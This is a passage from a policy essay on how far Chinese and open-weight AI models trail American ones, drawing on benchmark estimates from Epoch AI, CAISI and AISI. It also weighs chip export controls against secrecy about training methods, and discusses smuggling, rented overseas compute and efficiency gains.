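The formula gives the length of a rival's delay while the rival's handicap lasts, but secrets and chip shortages end differently. A secret method stops being an advantage soon after a rival learns it or discovers it independently, whereas a rival can't end a chip shortage by reading a paper or hiring an engineer. Cottier thought that someone would have matched GPT-3 within about six months even if OpenAI had published nothing. A laboratory that wants to stay 5.7 months ahead through secrecy therefore has to keep finding new secrets as its rivals learn the old ones.

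The formula also assumes that both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate. If the leader's grows tenfold a year and the rival's eightfold, the rival falls another 1.2 months behind every year. If the rival gets no new chips and only its methods improve, by 2.5 times a year, it falls behind by 7.2 months a year. A lasting block on new chips would therefore set the rival back much more than a single large secret would.

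National totals of computing power can mislead because no country trains one model on all its chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to be only three to six months behind America with a fifth of its computing power. It estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In its scenario, China starts to catch up in 2026 by putting most of its chips into a single national project. Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek still release competing models.

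### How far behind the rivals are

Several groups have directly measured the gap between American and Chinese models, and most of their estimates fall between four and eight months. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the top of the index in that period was American.

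Epoch AI used the same index to compare open-weight with closed-weight models from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, one month more than between January 2023 and October 2025. This method favours open models because it counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5 per cent of the random resamples that Epoch uses to allow for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months.

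The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (2026), reached a larger figure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It treats models as students taking an exam. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI estimated the models' abilities from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks. On its scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is a point higher succeeds 73 per cent of the time.

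The choice of tests explains most of this disagreement. On a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a private programming test built by CAISI, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and Opus 60. On abstract puzzles that are mostly kept from developers, DeepSeek scored 46 and Opus 63. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to look good, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which suggests that its own four-month figure is too low.

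The gap was smaller by the summer. In July CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released in June, was about as good overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In hacking it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute also found, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

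These comparisons did not show whether open models could repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking, so the gap had not clearly narrowed since the summer. The gap was about seven months on a different skill, checking photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

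Kimi K3 caused the sharpest disagreement. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, placed it third in the world in July, close to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute then wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought the model was at least four months behind, and probably six, because it did better on tests than in practice. He added that the months were "denser now" because models were improving faster. The joint British and American finding that K3 was well behind in hacking supports him, at least for that skill.

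Some reports give the gap as a percentage of test scores, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. Scores also bunch together as models approach full marks. On the public science questions, DeepSeek's score of 90 per cent was only six points below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but DeepSeek made two and a half times as many mistakes.

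With *g* at 10, a sevenfold shortage of chips should put China about ten months behind, which is longer than most of the measured gaps. A seven-month gap would correspond to a disadvantage of about 3.8-fold. Chinese developers may make up the difference by renting chips abroad, using distillation or using better methods. Growth may also be faster than tenfold. If it were 30-fold, a sevenfold shortage would put China seven months behind. American companies don't release all their best models, so their real lead may be longer than outsiders can measure.

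The formula fits differences between companies even less well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. By the formula, that alone should have put Zhipu at least a year behind, but its GLM-5.2 was about six months behind. Compute matters a great deal, but a company can partly make up for having less of it.

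### Why chips are easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, makes a fuller case than Buchanan's for controlling chips. Officials can count chips and look up each one's speed, but nobody has a good unit for measuring how much of a training method has leaked.

A chip can also do only one job at a time, so if a Chinese company uses a thousand chips to train a model, nobody else can use them until it has finished. But a spy can copy a file of weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A seller can therefore keep a chip from a buyer by not delivering it, whereas the owner of a secret has to stop every possible leak.

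Finally, few companies can make advanced chips. A government can restrict chips by starting with three companies, whereas to restrict algorithms it has to deal with every researcher in the field. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography equipment, which prints the finest patterns on a chip.

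### Flynn's warning about chipmaking equipment

In 2020 Flynn agreed that hardware was the right target but thought the United States should start with the machines that make chips. If it restricted only the chips, he warned, China would invest in making its own, and America and its allies would lose control of the supply. His example was a Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight. When export controls kept Intel from supplying its processors, China used processors of its own design, and the TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer for two years. Hundreds of millions of dollars in sales that Intel lost went to Chinese chip designers, who also gained experience.

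Flynn thought China would find the machines much harder to replace. At the time, a single company made a few dozen of the most advanced lithography machines a year and charged $116 million for each. American, Japanese and Dutch companies had about 94 per cent of the whole market for chipmaking equipment.

The United States broadly followed the order that Flynn recommended, so it never quite tried the policy that Flynn warned against. From 2019 it persuaded the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China. In October 2022 it restricted both advanced AI chips and more types of chipmaking equipment, and Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own equipment rules in 2023.

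China responded by making more of its own chips, as he expected, but it has not been able to make enough. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

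People disagree about the quality of Huawei's chips. David Feith, who served in the Trump administration and wants stricter controls, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap was widening (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). Epoch AI has judged that Chinese chips were closing the gap in specifications, but that their software was unreliable and poorly documented. Unreliable software can make a chip a poor choice for a training run that lasts weeks, even if its specifications are good. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep training with Western chips whenever they could get them.

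Feith rejects the idea that controls are the reason China makes its own chips. China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars, which the United States never restricted in this way, and its push for self-reliance is older than the chip controls. This is a fair point about Beijing's intentions, but controls also give Chinese chip makers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, just as earlier controls led the TaihuLight's builders to use Chinese chips. Flynn's warning seems right for a country that can get chipmaking machines, but so far China has not been able to get the most important ones.

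China can still get many kinds of chipmaking equipment. Feith says it buys enormous amounts from Japan and the Netherlands, and from American companies that ship from other countries. If Huawei's output grows much faster than Epoch AI expects, these sales will be a likely reason.

### What the controls have cost Chinese developers

Chinese executives have complained for years that they don't have enough chips. The best recent evidence is a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), published a week after the new American rule on remote access took effect. People familiar with Moonshot's plans said the company normally expects about six months between major models. They expect the interval to grow to a year or longer if the company loses all its overseas computing.

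A longer interval between releases leaves customers with older models. A developer's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. Moving from six to twelve months would therefore increase Moonshot's average lag by about three months, and its lag just before each release would be six months longer than it is at that point now. This assumes that each new model is as close to the frontier on its release date as before, which is optimistic for a company with fewer chips for experiments.

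Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November, but it has fallen behind schedule. One source said that better American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Because the delay began before the rule, it is stronger evidence for the importance of distillation than for that of chip controls.

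These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the Moonshot figure is a forecast about a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened yet. A company also has reasons to exaggerate the harm to get more help from Beijing, or to play it down to investors. But The Business Times has also reported that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, which suggests the rule is having an effect.

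Export controls are only part of the reason for the sevenfold gap in chips between American and Chinese companies. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese laboratories were also short of money. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Even without controls, American companies would probably have several times as many chips as Chinese ones.

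### Smuggled, rented and more efficient chips

Smugglers have also gotten many chips past the controls. Epoch AI estimates that they brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Without those chips, China would have had two thirds as much, which at tenfold growth a year would have added about two months to its delay.

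In 2024 and 2025 Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through Malaysia. Even if officials miss hundreds of thousands of chips, investigators can still find traces of them later in trade data. They can rarely find such traces when someone copies a training method.

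Chinese companies have also been able to use chips legally without importing them. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the Singapore-based company Megaspeed supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, which will work only if the data centres tell the truth or someone checks.

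The US government created some of the gaps in chip controls itself. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also dropped a restriction on selling chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Feith, subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips until BIS issued a clarification on 31 May 2026. In December 2025, the administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip. China had received none by April 2026, perhaps because its government wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei.

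The other way to cope with a shortage of chips is to use more efficient methods. In November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to the company, matches models three or four times its size. Zhipu gains on everyone if it keeps the technique secret, but if it publishes the technique, American companies can use it too, and their advantage in chips is as large as before. Chinese developers publish a good deal, so their efficiency gains probably help them less against American rivals than journalists suggest.

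Chip controls are better at keeping a country behind the leader than at permanently denying it a particular capability, because efficiency gains reduce the number of chips that capability requires. If methods improve 2.5-fold a year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train this year will take 4,000 next year and 1,600 the year after.

### Comparing what a government can control

| | Can the owner exclude others? | Can anyone see a breach? | Is there a substitute? | How fast does the advantage fade? | What does control cost? |
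|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Only while they are secret | Rarely | Often, through independent discovery | Within months, or at once after a leak | Slower research and less exchange of ideas |
| Released weights | No | Hardly ever | Other open models | Within months, though harmful uses last longer | A burden on honest users for little gain |
| Unreleased weights | Yes, with very strong security | Sometimes, usually after the theft | Open models some months behind | In about four to eight months | Expensive security and slower work |
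| Access to a model | Partly, because users can lie | Sometimes, from patterns of use | Open models, and answers already saved | As fast as for unreleased weights | Lost customers and identity checks |
| Training data | Yes, if few people hold it | Rarely | Simulation or new collection, for some data | From months for combat footage to decades for virus data | Slower science |
| Chips | Mostly, despite smuggling | Often, in large numbers | Huawei's chips, in small quantities | Slowly, while controls on equipment hold | Lost sales and Chinese retaliation |

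Chips do best on the first three questions, but controlling them can provoke retaliation. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, then shelved the rule after China threatened to retaliate. Feith sees the lack of such a rule as a basic loophole, since a listed company can buy through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. Keeping a training method secret doesn't provoke retaliation, and a company will often do it without the government's help. But the company may never learn that a rival has the method, so neither it nor the government can be sure how large its lead is.

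Chip controls and security for model weights also compensate for each other's weaknesses. Chip controls do little against a thief who steals a finished model, since a few dozen chips are enough to run it, while securing the weights doesn't stop a rival with plenty of chips from training its own model. Using both leaves a rival with fewer options than using either alone, though it also gives the rival more reason to distil.

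For hacking, the months matter mainly because defenders can use them. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which companies can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has models as good. They will have to work fast. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.
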